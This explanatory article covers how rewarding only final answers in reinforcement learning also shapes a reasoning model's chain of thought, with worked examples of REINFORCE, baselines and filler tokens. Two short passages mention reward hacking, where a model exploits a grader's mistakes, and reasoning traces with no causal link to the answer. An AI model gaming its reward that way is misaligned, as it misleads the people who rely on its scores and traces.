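# Why rewarding only the final answer also trains the reasoning before it

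## What is being trained when a model reasons before it answers?

A reasoning model is a language model that generates working text before it gives an answer. Given a word problem about pizza slices, for example, it writes a few lines of arithmetic and then the total. Researchers call this working text a chain of thought, a scratchpad or a reasoning trace. Developers train models to produce it. OpenAI writes in its system card for the o3 and o4-mini models that it trains them to reason with reinforcement learning, and that they can generate a long internal chain of thought before responding. In a common form of this training, a program scores only the answer, not the text before it. The effect of this score depends on how a language model produces text.

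### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, but other languages are split into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary, and receives each token only as its number on that list.

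In the textbook's running example, a model is given the phrase "So long and thanks for" and assigns the next word "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program then samples the next word, which means it draws a random number and uses it to pick a word according to these probabilities. If it picks "all", the program adds that to the text and the model computes new probabilities for the next word, now giving "the" 0.77, "your" 0.17, "our" 0.04 and "of" 0.02. This repeats until the model produces a token that means stop. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can lead to quite different texts, and because each token becomes part of the context for the next, an early draw can affect everything after it.

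The probability of a whole continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. The chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a text of a thousand tokens, the product is too small to be convenient, so people work with its logarithm instead, which is the sum of the logarithms of the individual probabilities. In this example, −0.82 for "all" and −0.26 for "the" add up to −1.08. These logarithms are never positive, and a sum closer to zero means the text is more likely. Every token in the output contributes one term to the sum, whatever the token is and wherever it appears.

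### Parameters, gradients and updates

The probabilities come from a neural network, a very long calculation whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training a model means changing these numbers. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models has 116.8 billion parameters, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

The gradient tells the training program which way to change them. Pick some quantity that ought to go up, such as the log-probability of a certain word in a certain place. For each parameter, the gradient records how fast that quantity would rise if the parameter rose by a tiny amount. An update then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction the gradient gives. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the rule in one line, which in plain symbols is

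new θ = θ + α × (gradient of J)

where θ stands for all the parameters together, J for the quantity to be raised, and α for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

As its last step, the network gives each token a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If we treat the score of "all" as a separate parameter, and "all" has a probability of 0.44, the slope of its log-probability with respect to its score is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. Raising the score by 0.1 increases the probability of "all" from 0.44 to about 0.465. Because the probabilities must still add up to 1, every other token in that position becomes less likely. The probability of "the", for example, drops from 0.33 to about 0.315.

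Real updates are less tidy than this. A large network uses the same parameters for its predictions at every position, so no parameter affects only one word, and a single update changes many parameters at once.

### One stream for the trace and the answer

The prompt, x, is the text given to the model. The trace, z, is the reasoning the model generates before the answer. The answer, y, is the final part of the output and the part that gets a score.

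The same process produces both z and y, as the format of the gpt-oss models shows. OpenAI's guide to the format, called harmony, describes labelled "channels" for the model's messages. The "analysis" channel holds the chain of thought, and the "final" channel holds the answer for the user. A third, "commentary", mostly carries calls to outside tools. In the guide's example, the user asks for the sum of 2 and 2. The model restates the question in the analysis channel and adds, "Simple arithmetic. Provide answer." It then writes "2 + 2 = 4." in the final channel.

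For the network, all of this is one list of 36 numbers, which breaks down as follows.

| Position in the list | Number of tokens | What the tokens are |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3 | A marker that announces a channel, the label "analysis", a marker that opens the text |
| 4–21 | 18 | The trace |
| 22–27 | 6 | A marker that closes the message, a marker that starts a new one, the word "assistant", the channel marker again, the label "final", the marker that opens the text |
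| 28–35 | 8 | The answer |
| 36 | 1 | A marker that ends the output |

The digit 2 is token number 17 in the vocabulary whether it appears in the trace or the answer, and the plus sign and the full stop also keep their numbers. The model samples the markers and labels in the same way as the words around them, so it even moves from reasoning to answering by predicting the next token, which training has made likely at a suitable moment.

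*What Is Reasoning*, a blog post from August 2026, says that traces "really are just text". A parser, an ordinary program outside the model, looks for the "analysis" label and sends the text after it to a separate place. The post describes other models that use one token to open the thinking and another to close it. The software around such a model can switch the thinking off by inserting the closing token itself, so that the model continues as if the reasoning were already over.

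The division does matter to the people who display the text. The model card explains channels as a sign of each message's intended visibility, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers not to show the raw trace to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal instructions that the developer meant to keep private. But hiding the trace from a user does nothing to hide it from the network. When the model samples the first token of the answer, the whole trace is already in its context, and the probabilities for that token depend on it. (Once the answer is complete, the software normally drops the trace before the user's next question.)

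In symbols, with the markers between the two parts counted as part of z:

p(z, y | x) = p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

log p(z, y | x) = log p(z | x) + log p(y | x, z)

The vertical bar means "given". The first term on the right of the second line is a sum with one entry for each token of the trace, and the second is a sum with one entry for each token of the answer. In the example above, the trace is about twice as long as the answer, but on hard problems the ratio is much larger. According to the model card, the smaller gpt-oss model uses an average of over 20,000 trace tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Nearly all the entries in the two sums then come from the trace.

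### Training on given text and training on sampled text

Developers train a language model in several stages, which can be grouped into two kinds by where the training text comes from.

In supervised training, the text comes from outside the model. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, it comes from an enormous collection of web pages and books. The model predicts each next token, and the update raises the probability of the token that actually comes next in the text. Instruction tuning, a later stage, works the same way on pairs of instructions and responses, except that the model learns to predict only the response, with the instruction as context (Jurafsky and Martin).

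One of the textbook's examples is a school math problem. Albert buys two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 slices each, and eats all of it. How many slices does he eat? Somebody has written a solution that adds 32 slices from the large pizzas to 16 from the small ones and ends with the number 48 after a row of hash signs. Supervised training on this solution would raise the probability of each of its tokens, and so push the model towards its steps, their order and their wording, even if the model would have solved the problem differently by itself.

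Reinforcement learning can use the same problem but keep only the 48 from the solution. The model samples its own attempts, say eight, each with its own trace and answer. A scoring program gives each attempt a number, called the reward. The update then changes the parameters to make high-reward attempts more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the next token given all the text so far. Lambert describes a cycle, often repeated thousands of times or more, in which the policy generates completions, a scorer rates them, and the optimiser takes gradient steps on the result.

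Nobody has to supply a reasoning trace for this training, but it can learn only from the model's own attempts. If none of the eight attempts reaches 48, there is no success to make more probable. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes a subtler problem. When the starting model is poor, even correct intermediate steps may lead to a correct final solution too rarely, and training may settle on something worse.

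### The outcome reward

For the pizza problem the scoring program can be very simple. It finds the final number in the answer and compares it with 48:

R = 1 if the number is 48, and R = 0 otherwise.

An outcome reward is a number computed from the answer alone. The task need not involve arithmetic. The lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* gives the example of a program that should return Fibonacci numbers. The reward is 1 if the code passes its tests, one of which checks that the tenth number is 55. Jurafsky and Martin add tasks in which the checker tests a response's form, such as whether it contains certain keywords, rather than its correctness.

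The alternative is a process-based reward, which evaluates the steps as well. This usually requires a second neural network to grade the reasoning, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) warns that such a grader can lead to reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. Checking whether the final answer is 48 takes little compute and is much harder to fool, but it provides very little information, as three attempts at Albert's pizza problem show.

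The first attempt computes 2 × 16 = 32 and 2 × 8 = 16, adds them, and answers 48. The second misreads the order as three large pizzas, computes 3 × 16, and also answers 48. The third matches the first until the last line, where it adds 32 and 16 and gets 46. The rewards are 1, 1 and 0, so the second attempt is rewarded despite its misreading, and the third gets nothing for its two correct multiplications. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* states the general problem that the verifier does not specify which intermediate choices led to success, so a model can in principle receive reward repeatedly while relying on wrong steps. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) adds that a trace may be detailed and easy to check but still have no causal link to the answer.

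Orderly reasoning can emerge even when only the final answer is rewarded. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a case simple enough for proof. The prompt lists, in any order, the arrows that make up two separate chains of points, and names a starting point. The task is to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. Under standard assumptions of complexity theory, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) of any fixed depth cannot reliably do this in one step once the chains are long enough, but it can if it first generates intermediate points. The reward depends only on the final token, and it is 1 if that token is the right endpoint.

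Very different traces can earn that reward. Depending on its parameters, the model may go straight along the chain or wander back and forth for arbitrarily long before reaching the end. Both score close to 1, so the reward favours neither. Ran-Milo and colleagues nevertheless proved that training on final answers leads a simplified one-layer transformer to take the direct route, provided that enough of the training problems start near the end of their chain. Learning becomes infeasible when the data contain almost none of these easy problems. The proof covers a small artificial network on an artificial task, and by itself it settles little about models with billions of parameters. However, the paper also reports experiments with Qwen models on mathematical problems, whose results agree with the theory. It cites DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a case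 in which optimising only for correct final answers produced detailed reasoning traces.

In the chain task, the scoring program receives one token. In a competition problem, it receives a number of at most three digits, although the trace before that number may run to 20,000 tokens. Why does training change the trace when the program doesn't check it and nobody has told the model which steps to write?

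## Why does a reward on the answer change the probability of every reasoning token?

Training raises the average reward over many attempts, and that average depends on which reasoning traces the model tends to write. If some traces lead to the right answer more often than others, the model will score better by writing those traces more often, even if it gets no better at turning a trace into an answer. The gradient of the average reward therefore contains a term for each token of the trace.

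### A model with a one-token trace

An artificial model, small enough to calculate by hand, shows the effect. Its trace is a single token, A or B. After A it gives the right answer with probability 0.9, and after B with probability 0.3. A might be the start of a careful reading of the pizza order, for example, and B the start of a hasty one. The model has one adjustable parameter, a, which sets the probability of A:

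p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

At a = 0 the two tokens are equally likely, and a higher a makes A more likely. The parameter has no effect on the 0.9 and the 0.3, so training can change only the trace. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

J = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

Now raise a slightly. At a = 0, p(A) rises by 0.25 per unit of a, and p(B) falls at the same rate. The slope of J is therefore

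0.25 × 0.9 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.15

The scoring program never receives the trace, but J has a slope of 0.15 with respect to a parameter that affects only the trace.

This calculation uses the success rate after every possible trace, but a real model has too many traces to list. With only ten plausible tokens at each step, there are 10^100 different traces of 100 tokens. The training program therefore has to estimate the slope from a few sampled attempts, without being given success rates like the 0.9 and 0.3 used here.

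### From the average reward to single tokens

For a single prompt x, the expected reward is an average over everything the model might write:

J = sum over all (z, y) of p(z, y | x) × R(y)

(Training also averages over prompts, but this doesn't affect what follows.) The trace enters in this first line because each reward is weighted by the probability of the whole output, including the trace, even though R depends only on y. Similarly, the chain task of Ran-Milo and colleagues averages over complete outputs, although the reward depends only on the last token.

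It is possible to make z disappear from the formula by first adding up all the ways of reaching each answer:

p(y | x) = sum over all z of p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

J is then the sum of p(y | x) × R(y) over all answers. But the probability of each answer still depends on p(z | x), so changing the trace probabilities changes J.

The next step is to take the gradient. R(y) comes from a fixed checking program and does not vary with the parameters, so only the probabilities have a slope:

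gradient of J = sum over all (z, y) of R(y) × gradient of p(z, y | x)

The sum still runs over every possible text. To estimate it from samples, one needs to write it as an average, in which each term has the probability of its text as a factor. A rule from calculus supplies the missing factor. The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity inside it divided by that quantity, so

gradient of p = p × gradient of log p

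and therefore

gradient of J = sum over all (z, y) of p(z, y | x) × R(y) × gradient of log p(z, y | x)

This is the average value of R(y) × gradient of log p(z, y | x) over texts that the model samples. A program can sample some texts, work out this product for each and take the mean. Since the log-probability of a text is a sum with one entry per token, its gradient is also such a sum. For one sampled text, the estimate is

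R(y) × (sum over trace tokens of gradient of log p(token | text before it) + sum over answer tokens of gradient of log p(token | text before it))

Researchers call this the REINFORCE estimator, after a family of algorithms that Williams (1992) described in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. It is unbiased, meaning its average over many samples equals the true gradient.

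The same reward multiplies every term inside the bracket. When an attempt earns a reward of 1, each token's term, from the first word of the trace to the last digit of the answer, pushes the model to make that token more likely in that place. The push on a token's own score is larger the less likely the token was. Because all positions share the same parameters, these pushes can conflict, and a token may end up less likely after the update even though its own term pushed its probability up.

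Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that with a reward of 0 or 1, J is the probability of a correct answer, averaged over the questions. The basic form of REINFORCE is designed to raise exactly this probability. Each update resembles a supervised one, except that the model wrote the text and the reward sets the weight. Lambert's sample code implements this in two lines, one that adds up the log-probabilities of the completion's tokens and one that multiplies the total by the weight. Standard software then computes the gradient.

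The gradient must include the trace's terms even though only the answer is scored. In the one-token model, the parameter a appears only in the trace's term, so without that term the estimated slope is always 0, while the true slope is 0.15. The model would keep choosing A half the time, however often A led to success.

### The estimate in numbers

At a = 0, the slope of log p(A) with respect to a is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the slope of log p(B) is −0.5. An attempt has four possible outcomes.

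| Trace | Answer | Probability | Reward | Reward × slope | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.45 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.225 |
| A | wrong | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | right | 0.15 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.075 |
| B | wrong | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.15, the exact slope. The training program never used the numbers 0.9 and 0.3, which affected the result only through how often each row came up.

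A single rewarded attempt can make the model worse at the task. With a learning rate of 1, a rewarded A moves a from 0 to 0.5, which raises p(A) to about 0.62 and J to about 0.67. A rewarded B moves a to −0.5, which lowers J to about 0.53. This second case happens in 15% of attempts. Rewarded As are three times as common, so the average step is in the right direction. That step is 0.15 and would raise J to about 0.62.

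In this simplest form of the estimator, the two failures in the table have no effect. They do have an effect when the program subtracts a baseline from the reward.

### Why the reward needs no slope

Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the final result through each step of the calculation to find how a small change in that step would change the result. It fails at two points when applied to the reward itself.

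The scoring program is one step that backpropagation can't pass through. It gives an answer of 46 a score of 0 and an answer of 48 a score of 1, with no gradual transition between them.

The other is the sampling of tokens. Suppose the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks A if the number is below p(A). With p(A) = 0.5 and a draw of 0.40, it picks A. If training had made p(A) 0.501 instead, the same draw would still give A, leading to the same answer and reward. For this draw, the reward has a slope of zero until p(A) falls to 0.40, where the token switches to B. The expected reward J, however, changes smoothly with p(A) because it averages over many draws. Raising p(A) from 0.5 to 0.501 produces, on average, one extra A in every thousand attempts, which raises J by 0.0006.

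REINFORCE takes the gradient of the log-probabilities and multiplies it by the reward. In *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) call this method the score function estimator. They state that it needs only the reward's values, not its derivatives, and remains valid when the reward is discontinuous or the sampled quantity is discrete. The probabilities must vary smoothly with the parameters, as a language model's do.

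Some kinds of random choice allow a more direct method. Williams gives the example of a unit whose output follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The output can be written as μ + σ × noise, with the noise drawn separately. A small increase in μ then increases the output by the same amount, so backpropagation can continue through it. Schulman and colleagues call this a pathwise derivative and prefer it in many cases because it tends to be less noisy. It has no direct counterpart for ordinary tokens because the model cannot write a token halfway between "all" and "the". For a unit with only two possible outputs, Williams showed that the slope with respect to the output need not be related to the slope with respect to its probability.

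*Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) defines the gradient of a sampling operation as zero. In a reasoning model, the gradient terms for the answer therefore treat the sampled trace as fixed text. Backpropagation from the answer's log-probability still passes through the network's internal calculations at the trace's positions, because the network used them to predict the answer. This can change how the model processes a trace that contains token A. But backpropagation stops before the random draw that produced A, so it provides no evidence about whether drawing B would have been better. That evidence comes from the trace's own terms, where the reward multiplies the gradient of log p(A) or log p(B), depending on which was drawn.

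### One action or twenty thousand

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions and collects rewards. A language model's action could be its whole output or each token. According to Lambert, many implementations treat the whole output as a single action, although the general theory allows an action at every step. If a developer thinks of the output as one action, it may be unclear why individual tokens in the reasoning trace should get credit.

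With one reward at the end, the choice makes no difference. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, works through both versions to correct a remark he had made on a podcast. In the one-action version, the estimate is

R × gradient of log p(whole output)

In the many-action version, each token has its own weight, the sum of all rewards from that token onwards, known as the return or reward-to-go:

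sum over tokens t of G_t × gradient of log p(token t | text before it)

If every reward before the end is zero, G_t equals R for every token. R then moves outside the sum, and the remaining sum is the gradient of the whole output's log-probability. The two formulas therefore give the same value for every sample, not just on average.

The equality depends on counting a late reward in full. Reinforcement learning often applies a discount, which multiplies a reward by a factor slightly below 1 for each step between the action and the reward. With a discount of 0.999 per token, a reward 20,000 tokens away would shrink to about two billionths of its size, and the start of a long trace would get almost no credit. Lambert explains that training language models from human feedback normally uses a factor of 1, because the goal is to improve the completion as a whole.

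### The rule that drops earlier rewards

The two versions give tokens different weights when some of the reward arrives before the final answer. Suppose a checker for the pizza problem gave one point when the model correctly worked out the 32 slices from the large pizzas, and another for the final 48. In the one-action version, every token in a fully correct attempt would get a weight of 2. In the many-action version, the tokens up to the 32 would get a weight of 2, and those after it a weight of 1, because only the second point is still to come.

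Leaving out the earlier point does not change the average update. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, an appendix to its Spinning Up tutorial, proves this under the heading "Don't Let the Past Distract You". The proof works because the slopes of the log-probabilities at any position average to zero. In the one-token model, the average is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0. In general, each slope multiplied by its probability gives the slope of the probability itself, and these slopes must cancel because the probabilities always add up to 1. A reward that the model has already earned multiplies the slopes for all possible next tokens by the same number, so its contribution also averages to zero. It does add noise, which is why Jang concludes that the many-action version has the lower variance when there are rewards along the way.

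This rule keeps the reward for every token of the trace, because it removes only rewards that come before a token. The program computes the reward after the answer, which itself comes after the trace, so there is no earlier reward to remove. The first token of a 20,000-token trace therefore gets the same factor R as the last token of the answer.

*ARCA* (2026), a paper on how to assign credit more finely, describes the basic estimator as assigning the same number to every token. The resulting estimate is correct on average but very noisy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that when a long completion gets one final reward, it is hard to tell which tokens were responsible for the success or failure. According to Schulman and colleagues, the variance of such an estimator often grows in proportion to the number of sampled variables. Jang calculates that it can grow with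 the square of the length in the worst case, when the terms for different tokens tend to vary together. An output of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, and every pair can add to the variance.

### Credit for choices that nobody grades

The mechanism is much older than language models. The learner in Williams's 1992 paper is a network of simple units, each of which draws its output at random. Some of them, the output units, send their results to the environment. Others are hidden and only pass their results on to further units. The environment returns a single number, and this number goes to all the units, including hidden ones whose outputs it never received. Each unit then changes its weights by

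learning rate × (reward − baseline) × eligibility

where the eligibility is the slope of the log-probability of the output that the unit drew. For a unit that outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, using the same curve as p(A) above, the eligibility is the output minus p, multiplied by the unit's input. With p = 0.5 and an input of 1, this is +0.5 or −0.5, as in the table.

The reasoning trace plays the same role as the hidden units in Williams's network. Williams proved that the average update of the whole network points in a direction that increases the expected reward, and that it follows the gradient exactly if all the weights have the same learning rate. A unit needs no information about how its output affected the others. He described the method as measuring the correlation between variations in a unit's own behaviour and variations in the performance of the whole network. Likewise,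 the update for the one-token model raises the probability of A because success follows A more often, without using any information about how A helps with the answer.

Williams also treated the case in which a network runs for many steps and gets one reward at the end. He imagined a copy of the network for each step, all with the same weights, and added up the weight changes from all the copies. A language model closely matches this case, since it uses the same parameters to predict every token. The eligibilities do not depend on the reward, so a program can add them up while the network is running and multiply the total once the reward arrives. Williams found this version especially slow, which did not surprise him, because it works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

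His theorems describe the average update and do not guarantee where training will end up. He noted that one closely related learner with two actions always has some probability of settling on the worse action, even though its average update always favours the better one. The same could happen in the one-token model. An unlucky early series of rewarded Bs would make A rare, leaving few samples from which the model could learn how much better A is.

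When training changes the first tokens of a trace, it also changes the texts that the model will later have to continue. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 1999) proved that the gradient needs no extra term for this shift. In its policy gradient theorem, each action contributes the slope of its probability multiplied by Q, the average reward that follows that action. The gradient is the sum of these contributions over all the situations the agent encounters, weighted by how often each situation occurs. Q already includes the benefit of reaching better situations later. In the one-token model, Q is 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B, so the sum is 0.25 × 0.9 + (−0.25) × 0.3 = 0.15. If the program uses the actual reward from a single attempt in place of the unknown Q, the result is REINFORCE.

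Schulman and colleagues extended the idea to almost any calculation that mixes random and ordinary steps. They draw the calculation as a graph, with an arrow from one quantity to another if the first directly helps to determine the second. In their general rule, the gradient has one term for each random choice that depends directly on the parameters. This term is the gradient of the choice's log-probability multiplied by the sum of all the costs reachable from the choice by following the arrows. (A reward is a negative cost.) A second part of the rule covers costs that depend on the parameters without any random choice in between. This part is zero when the reward comes only from comparing the sampled answer with 48, because the comparison uses none of the model's parameters.

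In the graph of a reasoning model, arrows lead from each token to all later tokens, and from the answer to the reward. A trace token has no direct arrow to the reward, but many paths connect it to the reward through the answer. It therefore gets the reward as its factor, and leaving the trace out of the sum would change the average update. Suppose the program scores the first number in the final channel and ignores everything after it. If the model adds a remark after that number, no path leads from the remark to the reward, so a developer could leave the remark's tokens out of the sum without changing the average update.

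The arrows show only possible influences. They lead to the answer from a filler phrase as well as from a crucial multiplication, and both get the same factor in a rewarded attempt.

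## Does a reasoning token get credit if it made no difference to the answer?

In a single rewarded attempt, a reasoning token gets credit even if it made no difference to the answer. Over many attempts, the pushes on a choice that doesn't affect the reward cancel out. Both statements are true of the same training program, so neither disproves the other.

### A filler token

Suppose the artificial model now writes two tokens before its answer. The first is A or B, as before. The second is "so" or "well", each with probability 0.5, and it has no effect on what follows. The model still succeeds 90% of the time after A and 30% of the time after B, so its overall success rate is 60% with either word. A separate parameter, c, which also starts at 0, sets the probability of "so" just as a sets the probability of A. The slope of the second token's log-probability with respect to c is +0.5 for "so"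 and −0.5 for "well".

| Filler | Answer | Probability | Reward | Reward × slope | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | right | 0.30 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.15 |
| so | wrong | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| well | right | 0.30 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| well | wrong | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0, but no single rewarded attempt has an effect of 0. With a learning rate of 1, a success with "so" moves c to 0.5 and raises the probability of "so" to about 0.62, while a success with "well" moves c to −0.5 and lowers that probability to about 0.38. So 60% of attempts change how often the model writes a word that has no effect on the answer.

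### Why the pushes cancel

The cancellation does not depend on the two words being equally likely. At any position, the model has a probability p(v) for each token v in its vocabulary. The average gradient of the log-probability is

sum over v of p(v) × gradient of log p(v)

= sum over v of gradient of p(v)

= gradient of (sum over v of p(v))

= gradient of 1 = 0

The same cancellation lets a program drop rewards that came before a token. It has no standard name, but OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of the Spinning Up tutorial, calls it the expected grad-log-prob lemma.

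Now let Q(v) be the success rate when v comes next. For a filler, Q(v) is the same number for every option, so it multiplies an average of zero and the result is zero. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, where one parameter sets p as above, the average push is

p × (1 − p) × (Q of the first − Q of the second)

This gives 0.15 for A and B, as before, and 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.6) = 0 for the filler. A phrase that raised the success rate from 0.60 to 0.62 would get 0.005. The average credit depends only on how much the choice changes the success rate.

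A word also gets no credit on average merely because it tends to appear in good attempts. Suppose the model writes "so" 80% of the time after A but only 20% of the time after B. Then 65% of successful attempts contain "so". But the success rate is 0.9 after A and 0.3 after B with either word, which means the choice of filler still gets no credit on average. The random draw works like a small randomised trial that compares the two words after the same preceding text. "So" will become more common overall, because A becomes more common and "so" usually follows it. If p(A) rises from 0.5 to 0.62, the share of attempts with "so" rises from 50% to about 57%, while the probability of "so" after A stays at 80%.

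### Subtracting a baseline

The lemma also allows a program to subtract a reference value, the baseline b, from the reward. The result is an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better the attempt did than expected:

advantage = R(y) − b

The subtracted part, b × gradient of log p, averages to zero as long as b does not depend on the token the model draws. However, b can depend on the text before that token. According to the lecture notes *ESE650 Note2 Var reduction*, b can even be an average over all the tokens that could come next, since this average is fixed before the draw.

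In the artificial model, the natural baseline is the success rate of 0.6, which gives a success an advantage of +0.4 and a failure an advantage of −0.6. Each success pushes the filler by 0.2 in one direction or the other, and each failure pushes it by 0.3. The average push is still 0, so the variance is the average squared push. The baseline reduces it from 0.6 × 0.5² = 0.15 to 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06.

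For A and B, the average push is still 0.15, but the attempts contribute to it differently. Failures had no effect without a baseline, but now a wrong answer after B contributes the most, +0.105, because it makes B less likely and therefore A more likely. A right answer after A contributes +0.09, and the other two outcomes together subtract 0.045.

If the program had the exact success rate after every token, it could do better still. The exact advantage of a token is Q minus the average success rate before the token. It is +0.3 for A, −0.3 for B and 0 for either filler, so the filler would get no push in any attempt. Lambert notes that using the advantage gives the lowest theoretical variance if a program can compute it accurately. In practice the program has to estimate it. Some methods train a second network to predict the reward from the text so far, while others compare an attempt with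 further attempts at the same prompt. As Jang describes, the second kind gives every token in an output the same advantage, which means the filler "so" gets the same +0.4 as A.

A baseline doesn't change the average of the next update, but it can still affect where training ends up. In the artificial model, baselines of 0.2 and 1.0 give the filler the same variance, 0.10. With 0.2, most of the push comes from successes, which make the model more likely to repeat what it just wrote. With 1.0, successes have no effect, and failures push the model away from what it wrote. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compared such pairs of baselines on small problems and found that they led to different learning despite having identical variances. Low baselines made the learner "committal", so it kept choosing the same actions, while high ones made it less likely to repeat an action it had just taken.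 *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) likewise suggests that reducing committal behaviour may matter more than reducing variance. A committal learner could settle on a filler word because it happened to use that word in a few early successes.

### When a zero average does not protect a run

The lemma describes the average over all the attempts the current model might make, but a real run uses a limited number of them. With a baseline of 0.6 and a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred single-attempt updates typically leave c about 0.25 away from where it started, which puts the probability of "so" near 0.56 or 0.44. If c has drifted to 0.5, the average push is still zero, so the next updates are as likely on average to add to the drift as to undo it.

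Such drift can make a model's wording more uniform even though training favours no particular word. In the first table, every success moves the choice away from an even split, in one direction or the other. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed this for coin-flip rewards, using an idealised update rule. Entropy is highest when the probabilities are evenly spread. For a choice between two options, it falls on average as long as both probabilities lie between about 0.18 and 0.82, and rises when the choice is more lopsided. For a filler word, an ordinary reward also amounts to a coin flip, because it is unrelated to the word.

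Repeated updates on the same attempts cause a different problem. The lemma requires the attempts to come from the current model, but the first update changes the model. If a program takes four uncorrected steps on a single success that contains "so", the probability of "so" rises from 0.50 to 0.62, 0.71, 0.76 and 0.80. The program samples no new attempts between steps, so none containing "well" can offset the rise. OpenAI warns that after the first step on a batch, the quantity being minimised is no longer connected to performance, and that minimising it further usually makes the model much worse. Common algorithms therefore correct or limit the later steps.

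The third gap comes from shared parameters. So far the filler has had its own parameter, c. Suppose instead that a single parameter sets the probabilities of both A and "so". The filler's term still averages zero, but the term for A averages 0.15, so an average step raises both probabilities, and "so" goes from 0.50 to about 0.54. In a language model, all positions share parameters, so updates from the useful parts of a trace can raise or lower the probability of useless ones.

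Random rewards can test how far real algorithms depart from the average. If the program flips a coin instead of checking the answer, every token is a filler token and the true gradient is zero. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-Math 7B models on mathematics problems. With two methods designed to follow the true gradient, accuracy stayed flat. With PPO and GRPO, two common methods that limit or rescale their updates, accuracy changed considerably, and under GRPO it rose with one random seed and fell with another. In a simpler test with two equally good actions, GRPO tended towards whichever action was more likely at the start, but plain REINFORCE did not.

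*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Before training, 65% of the model's reasoning traces contained "code reasoning", in which the model writes code as part of its reasoning but doesn't run it. After training on rewards with little or no useful information, over 90% did. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a limit on how far an update can move a token's probability, which in their analysis amplifies habits the model already has. Other model families often showed no gain.

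Chen and colleagues dispute that clipping explains the accuracy gains. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and switching it off often improved the results. They did find that clipping lowered entropy. The cause of the accuracy gains is therefore unsettled, but code reasoning is a habit that measurably spread through the traces without any evidence from the reward that it was useful.

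### Vestigial reasoning

*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many patterns in reasoning traces are leftovers of this kind. The name refers to vestigial organs, which remain in a species after losing their original purpose. In the post's account, training reinforces patterns that accompanied high reward, whether or not the model needs them to reach its answer. Its author is fairly confident in the general picture but says parts of it could be significantly wrong.

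The main example is a model that approves or rejects loan applications. Unknown to the model, the right answer is always to approve Canadians and reject Americans. At first the model sometimes approves a Canadian by chance, after writing a trace about income and employment. The reward reinforces the whole text, including these irrelevant remarks. Over time the model learns the rule. It could do so by writing the applicant's nationality in the trace and reasoning from it, or by using the nationality directly when it computes the answer. Mentioning nationality may help early on, but once the model does equally well without the mention, including it brings no extra reward. The model then tends to keep whatever mixture of habits it has at that point.

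The lemma limits the first part of this argument, which moves from a single update to a lasting habit. A remark that makes no difference to the answer is reinforced in some attempts, but its own credit averages zero. It can still become a habit by chance, through shared parameters, or because it was once useful. To see how the last can happen, suppose the model writes "so" or "well" before choosing A or B, and it chooses A 70% of the time after "so" but only 30% after "well". The success rates are then 0.72 and 0.48, and "so" gets an average push of 0.06. When later training makes A almost certain after either word, the push on the filler disappears, but the model keeps the preference for "so" it has already learned.

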